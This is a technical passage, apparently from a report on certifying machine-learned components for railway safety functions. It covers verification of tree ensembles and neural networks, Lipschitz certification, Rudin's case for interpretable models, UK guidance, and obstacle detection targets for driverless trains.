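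A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, one for each leaf. Suppose a tree reports red if the redness is above 0.6. Otherwise it reports green if the brightness is above 0.1, and red if the picture is too dark to judge. Only the first leaf's box overlaps R, so the property holds. If R began at a redness of 0.5, it would also overlap the green leaf's box, and any point in that overlap would be a counterexample, such as a redness of 0.55 with a brightness of 0.5. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that checks a tree's local robustness in time proportional to its number of nodes.

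### Why many trees are harder than one

Developers often combine many trees into an ensemble that adds up their scores or takes a majority vote. Checking each tree separately no longer shows whether a change to the input can make the ensemble give a wrong output, because the changes that cause errors in different trees may be incompatible.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT to show how hard it can be to verify a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition becomes a small tree, which treats an input above 0.5 as "true". If the leaf where the condition fails has a large enough negative score, the ensemble's total is positive only when every condition holds. A verifier that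 could always decide quickly whether the total can be positive could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

This makes the problem NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but every known method of finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case. Calzavara and colleagues point out that for some ways of measuring the size of a change, the problem remains this hard even if every tree contains only one test.

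### Training only what can be verified

Calzavara and colleagues responded by restricting the ensembles. Their approach, which they call verifiable learning, turns Braband and Schäbe's proposal into an algorithm. The training program may only produce models that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Their example has three trees that compare the same measurement with 10, 12 and 17. The measured value is 11 and may change by up to 2, so it can be anywhere from 9 to 13. Lowering it to 10 makes the first tree vote wrongly, and raising it above 12 makes the second vote wrongly. No single value does both, so at least two of the three trees always vote correctly. Someone who checked each tree separately would find that two of the three can be made to vote wrongly, and might mistakenly conclude that the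 majority can be too.

The thresholds 10 and 12 cause this confusion because they are close together. In a large-spread ensemble, thresholds that different trees apply to the same measurement must be more than 2k apart, as 12 and 17 are for k = 2. A measurement that moves by at most k can then cross the thresholds of only one tree. To fool several trees, an attacker has to change different measurements, and those changes do not interfere with one another.

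If each measurement may change by up to k, the verifier can then check each tree separately and count how many can be fooled. An ensemble of 101 trees is robust if at most 50 can be fooled. If 51 can be, the changes that fool them combine into a counterexample. When the limit applies to the combined size of all changes, the verifier sorts the trees by the smallest change that fools each one and checks whether the first 51 changes together fit within the limit. For m trees with N nodes in total, the work grows in proportion to N + m log m.

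Training such an ensemble is harder than verifying it. Calzavara and colleagues first train an ordinary random forest with several times as many trees as they need. They pick one tree at random and repeatedly add the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest measurements. If thresholds are too close, the program moves them apart by random amounts and discards the tree if the conflicts persist. Selection alone did not work because any two trees of an ordinary forest broke the rule in their experiments.

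They tested the method on two image tasks (telling T-shirts from dresses and handwritten 2s from 6s), malware detection and web spam detection. The table shows the results for ensembles of 101 trees of depth 6, under the largest change tested on each data set. Robustness here is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly under every permitted change.

| Task | k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
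|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| Digits | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The large-spread condition did not reduce accuracy on the digits, but on malware it raised the error rate from 2% to 12%. An ordinary forest of 25 shallower trees also had a 12% error rate on malware, so the condition removed the whole benefit of using more and deeper trees. Robustness improved on every task, though barely on web spam.

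Verifying the large-spread ensemble on the whole digits test set took 129 seconds and 0.03 gigabytes of memory. SILVA, an established verifier, spent 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest, with limits of 60 seconds per input and 64 gigabytes of memory, and left 190 inputs undecided. Raising the time limit to ten minutes per input still left 166 undecided. Each tool checked a different ensemble, so these times compare combinations of ensemble and verifier, not the verifiers alone. Training took 137 seconds on the digits and about half an hour on web spam, but it is done only once per model.

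This work defines the permitted class by a numerical condition on the thresholds rather than by a model type such as "decision trees". An assessor could check the condition with a short program. The condition depends on k, so an ensemble trained for changes of 0.015 has no guarantee of fast verification for changes of 0.03. The approach also assumes that each tree casts one equal vote. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends it to boosted ensembles, whose trees contribute scores instead.

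### A two-neuron network by hand

Many neural networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two such units and one measurement x, the redness:

F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

It reports red if F(x) is positive. The property to prove is that F(x) > 0 for every x from 0.7 to 1.

Interval arithmetic calculates the range of each unit separately. As x goes from 0.7 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from 0.4 to 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0.4 and 1. In the second unit, 2x − 1.5 goes from −0.1 to 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible difference seems to be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is not enough to prove the property.

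But that −0.1 never occurs. It combines the first unit's value at x = 0.7 with the second unit's value at x = 1. To get the exact range, split the problem at x = 0.75, where the second unit switches on:

- For x from 0.7 to 0.75, the second unit outputs 0. F(x) = 2x − 1, which lies between 0.4 and 0.5.
- For x from 0.75 to 1, both units are on. F(x) = (2x − 1) − (2x − 1.5) = 0.5.

F(x) is therefore at least 0.4 throughout the region, and the property holds. The first unit needed no split, because the interval calculation had already shown that it is always on.

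The same procedure works for any ReLU network. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is linear, and linear programming can check the property. But n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fills a gap in an earlier proof and shows that the problem remains hard for networks with only one hidden layer. Requiring shallow networks, such as the one Braband and Schäbe suggest, therefore does not remove the worst-case difficulty.

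Some restrictions on the structure do help. A two-level lattice network computes a set of linear functions, takes the smallest value within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. The output can exceed a limit c only if all the functions in some group exceed c at the same input. One linear program per group can check this, so a network with 64 groups needs 64 linear programs rather than 2⁶⁴ cases. There is no such shortcut for proving that the output never falls below a limit, because a counterexample must put every group's minimum below the limit at the same input.

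### Networks with a limited slope

Developers can also limit how fast the output changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. If the score at some input is s, the answer therefore cannot change within a distance of |s|/L. Computing this certified radius takes one evaluation of the network, however many units it has.

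In the two-neuron example, each unit has a slope of at most 2, so L = 4 is a safe upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of their difference. At x = 0.8 the output is 0.5, which gives a certified radius of 0.125, although the answer stays red down to x = 0.5, a distance of 0.3. The true Lipschitz constant is 2, which would give a radius of 0.25, but finding the true constant of a large network is itself difficult. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies the complexity of finding this constant and of checking a network's sign.

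Developers usually multiply the limits of the layers instead. If each of ten layers can double a change, the product is 1,024 and the certified radius is probably too small to be useful. Developers therefore constrain the layers during training so that none can enlarge a change. Like the large-spread condition, this constraint limits what training can produce so that the proof takes little computation.

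Several certified radii can together cover a region. In the example, evaluating the network at 0.8 proves the property from 0.675 to 0.925, and evaluating it at 0.9 proves it from 0.775 to 1.025, so the two evaluations cover the whole range from 0.7 to 1. But at ten points per measurement, five measurements require 100,000 evaluations, and a colour picture of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 measurements.

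### Monotone models

In a monotone model, raising a given measurement either never lowers the score or never raises it. The lowest score in a box of inputs therefore occurs at one corner. If more redness always raises the score and more greenness always lowers it, an assessor can find the lowest score among all inputs with a redness of at least 0.7 and a greenness of at most 0.4 by evaluating the model once, at those two values, however large the model is.

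The two-neuron network happens to be monotone, so F(0.7) = 0.4 is its lowest value in the region, which matches the longer calculation. Its monotonicity is not obvious from the formula because one unit has a negative weight. Developers can guarantee monotonicity by using only activation functions that never decrease and non-negative weights between units. If a higher measurement should lower the score, they reverse its sign at the input.

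Ordinary training does not reliably make a network monotonic. A 2026 competition for neural network verifiers included 50 monotonicity checks on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and four tools found a counterexample to every one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The restriction also has to match the task. It makes sense for a measurement such as wear, since more wear should never increase a part's predicted remaining life, but not for individual pixels. A brighter red value in one pixel may be evidence of a red lamp, a brick wall or a tail light, depending on the pixels around it.

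### The collision-avoidance networks

Aircraft collision avoidance was the first prominent case in which researchers verified realistic neural networks. ACAS Xu is a system for unmanned aircraft that recommends a turn, or none, when another aircraft approaches. Its developers had stored the recommendations in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than three megabytes.

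Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. Developers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that tests could not exclude faulty behaviour between the tested points. Dedicated verifiers at the time could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units.

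Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. A simple verifier would split every undecided unit into "on" and "off" cases at the start. Reluplex instead treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the possible range of each unit, which often determines whether the unit is on. Every network tested had 300 units, but for each property the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks, was 69 or less.

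Reluplex proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under stated conditions. Proving one such property took almost eight hours in total. Proving a different property, about distant and slower aircraft, took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. It also ran out of time trying to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

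One counterexample confirmed a discrepancy, already seen in simulations, between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and slower, failed on 35 networks. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they can violate this property after advising a turn. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property, and a verifier cannot detect that kind of mistake.

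Katz and colleagues did not show whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. To prove that it does, engineers would also need a model of how both aircraft move.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verifiers the same networks, properties and time limits on hardware of similar cost. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets.

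The ACAS Xu networks are now easy for verification tools. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The fastest tools took about two seconds on many problems.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, improves on interval arithmetic by bounding each ReLU above and below by linear functions of the inputs. In the two-neuron example, the second unit's output is at most (5/3)(x − 0.7) for x between 0.7 and 1. Subtracting this bound from 2x − 1 leaves x/3 + 1/6, which is at least 0.4 on that interval, so the tool could prove the property without splitting. On larger networks, it computes these bounds on a graphics processor and splits units only where the bounds are too loose.

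| Problems | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
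| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every problem for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose units are harder to bound with straight lines. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. Some VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so their proofs cover a very small set of images.

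Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that result needs independent confirmation. The designers of the problem set had removed almost all cases with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore not expose a verifier that wrongly reports a proof.

The traffic-sign networks are the most similar to the signal reader. They use weights of +1 and −1 to save computing power, and the best of them recognises about 96% of German signs correctly. The winning tool found a small input change that altered the network's answer in 36 of 45 cases and proved robustness in none, so accuracy on ordinary images does not indicate that a robustness proof exists.

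Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. This often helps but does not guarantee a fast answer. For six image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, including 14% of the checks for one network. A large-spread ensemble avoids such unexpected timeouts because its structure limits the verifier's work on every input.

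### Deciding what to prove about a picture

Engineers could state the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs were physical quantities. The condition "closer than a given distance and approaching from the left" translates directly into ranges for the inputs. Nobody can write down similar ranges of pixel values that contain all pictures of red signals and no others.

For images, developers therefore mostly prove local robustness. In the transformer problems, each colour value may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. In another set of problems from the competition, the camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such proofs can rule out sudden changes in the model's answer when a known picture changes slightly. Fog, snow or a new type of lamp changes a picture far more, so the proofs do not cover them.

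Local proofs also leave the testing problem unsolved. Suppose developers take 3,000 independent pictures of red signals and prove that the component reads each one correctly and robustly. By the 3/n rule, they can claim with 95% confidence that the same holds for all but at most 0.1% of red signals. The proofs show more about each picture than ordinary tests would, but developers need just as many pictures to support the same failure rate.

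A few proofs cover the whole range of operation. The competition's safety-certificate problems require a property to hold in every state a controlled machine can reach within stated limits. The winning tool solved all 12, but the networks involved have at most six inputs.

Some researchers reduce a picture to a few inputs by placing a second network, a generator, in front of the one they want to check. The generator produces pictures from values such as the distance to a vehicle and a few numbers describing the surroundings. The verifier can then cover a whole range of distances instead of a neighbourhood of one picture. But the proof holds only for pictures the generator can produce. The generator is in effect a data model, so the developers have to show that it covers faded lenses and low sun, just as they would for a fitted bell curve.

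### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the proofs concern the full-precision model, while the deployed network's output depends on the precision and order of its calculations. A proof may therefore no longer hold when developers move the same parameters to a different chip.

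Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to attack neural network verification. They searched for inputs that fooled a network where a verifier had reported it robust. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certified radii.

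A developer can guard against rounding errors by proving that the output is some margin away from zero, instead of just that it has the right sign. In the two-neuron example, the output is at least 0.4, which is millions of times larger than the rounding errors in such a short calculation. For a deep network, the developer has to calculate how large the accumulated rounding error can get and prove a margin larger than that.

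Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported by a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, nnenum gave 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

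A false proof is more serious than a false counterexample, because it could put an unsafe component on a train rather than just waste some of the developer's time. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that other programs can check. For the simplest model classes, an assessor can already do without a large verifier. Checking a linear model takes one sum, checking a monotone model takes one evaluation, and a program that compares the leaves of a tree with a region is short enough to read line by line.

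## What accuracy the restricted models give up

A model that an assessor can check completely may misread more red signals than one that nobody can check, because its model type may not include the right decision rule. Suppose two measurements place each signal at a point in the unit square. Red signals are spread uniformly over a disc of radius 0.3 at the centre, and green signals are spread uniformly over the rest.

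A straight-line classifier detects every red signal only if the whole disc lies on the "red" side of the line. The best such line leaves a strip 0.2 wide for green, so the train stops needlessly at 72% of green signals. If the railway accepted needless stops at half the green signals, which is still far too many, the line would misclassify half the red ones, whatever its angle. An assessor could verify any of these lines with one simple calculation, but the component would be either unsafe or too prone to needless stops to be useful.

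A decision tree with four tests does much better. It reports red if both measurements lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so it misreads no red signals and stops the train at 11% of green ones. A neural network could follow the circle more closely, but it would be harder to verify.

### Errors from the class, the data and the training

EPSF separates these sources of error in a diagram with three boundaries: the real one between "path clear" signals and all others, the best one the chosen model class allows, and the one training actually produces. EPSF calls the diagram theoretical because some of these boundaries are unknown.

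The error from the model class is the gap between the true boundary and the best boundary the class can represent. Neither more data nor better training can close it. In the tree example, it is the area between the disc and the square around it. The gap between that best boundary and the one the trained model learns comes partly from the data and partly from the training.

Restricting the model class tends to increase the error from the class and reduce the other two errors. The invented figures below, in percent of signals misread, show how the balance can change if ten times as much data cuts the error from the data to a tenth.

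| Model and training pictures | From the class | From the data | From training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Network, 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Simple model, 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Network, 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

With 1,000 pictures the simple model is more accurate, and with 10,000 the network is.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

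Some researchers doubt that developers usually have to give up accuracy when they restrict models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment should rest on interpretable models. She defines these as models whose form the developer has limited so that people can follow them, or so that they obey known facts about the subject.

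Many developers instead keep a black box and train a simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and users can't tell which ones.

She also calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. Her evidence comes mostly from structured data, such as tables of meaningful quantities like age or income. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors as input. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. The short list is also safer to use, because if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with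 130 entries contain a mistake.

In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Performance improved more when people understood the results and corrected the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO, interpretable models did as well as black boxes.

### Why simple accurate models may exist

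Rudin suggests a general reason for these results. She defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. This set can be large because many quite different models often fit a finite data set about equally well, and a large set probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, and acknowledges that the simple model may be hard to find.

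The argument gets weaker as the safety target gets stricter. There may be many models within 1% of the best, but 1% is 200 times the 0.00005 that the SIL 4 budget allots to the learned algorithm, and a narrower margin can only reduce their number. Reoffending is also hard to predict because it depends on events that nobody can foresee at the time of release, so a simple model can match a complex one when both are often wrong. A signal's colour is already fixed when the camera sees it, so a good enough model could be right almost every time, and a simple model's extra errors would matter.

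The way developers search for simple models can also remove rules that safety needs. The program that found the three rules, CORELS, minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

An optimal rule-list algorithm can prove that no other list it considers does better, so any remaining shortfall on the training data comes from the model class or the penalty, not from a poor search. But if λ, the penalty for each rule, is 0.01, as in one of Rudin's illustrations, a new rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases. A rule for low sun that affected one signal in 1,000 would not be added. Developers would have to set λ below 0.001 or give dangerous errors more weight, and either change would probably make the list longer.

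Other results on structured data are less favourable to restriction. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread condition lowered accuracy by nine or ten percentage points on malware and web spam. They chose that condition to make proofs fast, not to make models readable, so the result does not refute Rudin, but it shows that a restriction can lose this much accuracy even on structured data. In the Siemens competition, where each data point had only two measurements, no type of model showed a clear advantage.

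Small differences in accuracy are hard to measure. If a simple model misreads 0.1% of red signals and a network misreads 0.05%, a test on 10,000 red signals produces about ten errors for the simple model and five for the network. Chance could easily produce that difference between two equally good models, so the simple model may have twice the dangerous failure rate even when a test finds no significant difference.

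### Replies to Rudin

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that simple models cannot adequately represent many interesting real problems. It also reports an argument from clinical medicine that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

*Stop comparing spells* illustrates this dilemma with two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements with a clear medical rationale and catches 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that are hard to interpret fully and catches 85%, or 100 more in every 1,000 cases. The paper still defends interpretable models, partly because developers often put too little effort into them before concluding that they are less accurate.

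Rudin proposes banning a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so that rule would allow the opaque model here if nobody could build such an alternative. A rule that fixed the permitted model types in advance would exclude the opaque model even if it saved more lives. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. On a railway, that would give the assessor at least a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by restricting model types.

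*No silver bullet* challenges the assumption that people can easily read explanations from interpretable models. Suppose a decision tree first tests whether brightness exceeds 0.1, and then, on both branches, reports red if redness exceeds 0.6. The path for a bright red lamp includes the brightness test, although its result makes no difference. In larger trees, a path can contain many such irrelevant tests. The paper proposes computing correct explanations from which no condition can be dropped. A program can do this very efficiently for decision trees and decision lists. This weakens the case for reading models by eye but supports choosing model types that programs can analyse quickly.

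### Certified image classifiers

Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tabular data, but the signal reader has to interpret pictures. For pictures, developers can use networks with a limited slope, which allow each answer to be certified against small changes. Researchers report two figures for such networks. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any change up to a stated size.

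Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. The table gives their best results on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

| Test | Size of change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
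| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of size 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step.

Unrestricted networks passed these clean accuracies years ago. Google's Vision Transformer reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 in 2020, and its CoCa network reached 91.0% on ImageNet in 2022. The certified networks make about 15 times as many errors on CIFAR-10 and almost five times as many on ImageNet. Part of the gap comes from the data, because Google trained its networks on vast collections of additional pictures.

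A limit on slope does not in principle exclude any boundary between two classes. The distance from a picture to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, never changes by more than the picture does, so it respects the limit and always has the right sign. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem that certain slope-limited networks can approximate any single-output function that respects the limit. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from the limited size of the networks, from training and from data.

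The experiments fit this account. When Hu and colleagues added computer-generated pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set, the clean accuracy of a network with 256 million parameters rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Doubling the network's size then raised the two accuracies to 92.7% and 81.7%. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares standard and slope-constrained networks on the same data sets, and reports that the constraint lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.66 percentage points.

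More training data may not close the gap soon. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. They also know of no transformer certified against changes of comparable size, because attention, the core operation in transformers, has no fixed limit on its slope. A rule requiring such certificates would exclude transformers, one of the most successful designs for perception.

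### What the gap means for detection

Suppose a signal reader had the CIFAR-10 error rates. The certified network would misread 7.3% of ordinary pictures and at most 18.3% of those altered by up to 36/255. The unrestricted network would misread 0.5% of ordinary pictures and, on the most pessimistic assumption, every altered one. On these figures, the certified network would make fewer errors only if worst-case alterations affected more than about 8% of pictures. Brau and colleagues note that small changes of this kind rarely arise by chance. Without an attacker, the certified network would therefore be less safe than the unrestricted one.

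The railway could be more cautious and stop the train whenever a reading had no certificate. On the CIFAR-10 figures, 11% of pictures get a correct classification but no certificate, so many stops would be needless. The rule would also miss some dangerous errors, because a network that confidently misclassifies a red lamp as green may also certify that reading.

Detection leaves even less accuracy to spare than classification, because the component has to find each object as well as classify it. The unrestricted network that Herd and colleagues tested missed about a third of the people in road pictures. Proving that small changes to a picture would not alter the network's outputs would not reduce that miss rate.

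### Simple rules on learned features

Developers often try to avoid this loss by splitting the component in two. A neural network h turns the picture into a few features, such as redness and brightness, and a simple rule g classifies them:

F(x) = g(h(x)).

The assessor can then verify g completely. If g outputs red whenever redness is at least 0.7, the component misreads a red signal only if h gives that signal a redness below 0.7. The failure probability is therefore at most the probability that h gives a red signal such a low value. Showing that that probability is low enough takes as many red signals as testing the whole component as a black box.

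Rudin describes a more elaborate version for pictures, which she and her colleagues developed by adding a layer to a deep network. The layer compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and the network chooses the species by adding up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from, and stresses that the comparisons are the model's actual computation rather than an explanation added later.

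The final sum is easy to read, but the network also learns how to measure similarity. An assessor can see that the component matched a lamp to a stored picture of a green lamp, but not why the network measured the two as similar. If the layers below the sum responded to the shape of the signal post, the sum would still be easy to read.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* offers some evidence that the choice of final classifier has little effect on accuracy. It tests three simple classifiers on top of the same kind of network: a linear one, a support vector machine and one that compares inputs with stored prototypes. Their clean accuracies are close on all three data sets. A rule that restricts only the final classifier may therefore leave most of what determines the component's errors unrestricted.

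EPSF's guidance counts a learned component as directly involved in the safety function even when the component supplies information to a conventional algorithm "already demonstrated to be safe". The developer has to determine how accurate that information is and include the result in the safety case for the whole system.

Splitting the component can still help, because engineers can test each feature separately and may be able to replace some learned features with formulas, such as the average colour within a known part of the picture. But the features must preserve the information needed for the decision. If a red signal and a green one beside a red-brick wall both give a redness of 0.8 and a brightness of 0.5, no rule that uses only those two features can distinguish them.

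### British guidance that makes simple models the default

Official guidance in Britain has favoured simple models without banning complex ones. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) as a guide for public-sector projects. Leslie recommends standard interpretable methods where possible, including decision trees, rule lists and linear or logistic regression, and says that they may be an overriding priority in safety-critical uses.

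Leslie accepts the use of a black box only if a team has thoroughly considered the risks, found that its task justifies one, and has additional tools that explain the outputs well enough to reduce those risks. He recognises that such explanations can misrepresent parts of a model, which is Rudin's objection to them. He still allows black boxes under these conditions because the most effective methods for images, speech and video will probably be opaque, a limit he calls the "interpretability wall".

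Leslie's list of black boxes includes neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, but Braband and Schäbe thought support vector machines might be easier to justify. Leslie would also count the large-spread ensembles as black boxes, although a program can check them quickly. A regulator that wanted to restrict model types would first have to decide whether the aim was human understanding or mathematical proof.

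Later guidance has expanded or replaced parts of this framework. The Alan Turing Institute (2021) summarises *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it published in May 2020 with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator. In that guidance, the ICO tells teams to consider their field, the possible impact, their data and whether their "processing needs" lead them to a black box. The Alan Turing Institute (2024) traces its newer series of workbooks to the 2019 guide. The national AI strategy of 2021 had recommended updating and expanding that guide.

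The UK Government (2025) published an *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* in February. In December, *Building trust in data and AI* (UK Government, 2025) introduced a new Data and AI Ethics Framework, which updates the Data Ethics Framework that Leslie's guide supplemented. The UK Government says the new framework does not replace technical or regulatory guidance, so a railway could not rely on it to justify a choice of model.

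### Where a restriction is affordable

Restricting the model type gives up little accuracy when a few physical measurements contain most of the relevant information and engineers know roughly where the boundary between safe and dangerous conditions lies. An alarm for overheating wheel bearings might need only the bearing's temperature, the air temperature and the train's speed. Engineers know that a hotter bearing is never safer, so a monotone model or a small tree could fit the task well. They should still train a flexible model on the same data and compare how often each model misses an overheating bearing at the same rate of false alarms. If the flexible model does clearly better, the permitted models may be too simple to fit part of the boundary.

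Some tasks need a curved boundary but have few inputs. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for example, take five measurements. Banning neural networks for such tasks would lose accuracy unnecessarily, because verifiers can already prove useful properties of these networks. A better restriction would limit the number of inputs and the size of the network.

A rule that allowed only linear models and small trees on raw pixels would rule out finding and reading a railway signal in a camera image. A rule that also allowed a network to extract the features would leave the hardest part of the task unrestricted. To keep the stricter rule, a railway would have to get the signal's state another way, such as by radio from the signalling system, and would then not need a learned component to read the lamp.

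## Driverless trains: combining tests, internal analysis, redundancy and monitors

A signalling system can tell a train by radio which signals are red, but it can't report a fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing. On most railways the driver watches for these. Driverless metros use tunnels, fences and platform doors to keep people and objects off the track. A driverless freight or regional train on open track has to detect obstacles itself.

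Engineers generally assume that detecting obstacles takes a neural network. Thomas and Conrad describe the task as difficult to formalise (*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, 2025). An obstacle can be a person, a cow, a pallet or a landslide, in any position and any light. Developers therefore define the task through labelled training pictures, which may be ambiguous, biased or incomplete. Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens also consider traditional automation insufficient on its own (*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, 2025).

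Testing alone would take too long to show that an obstacle detector is safe enough. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) sets a target of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour for a freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. It assumes that the train meets an obstacle, or has unusable camera data, twice a day. The detector may then miss at most one obstacle in 833,000, and a test to show this would need 2.5 million obstacles without a miss, by the 3/n rule. A purely model-oriented argument would need a data model of everything that can end up on a railway track. Developers therefore combine several partial arguments.

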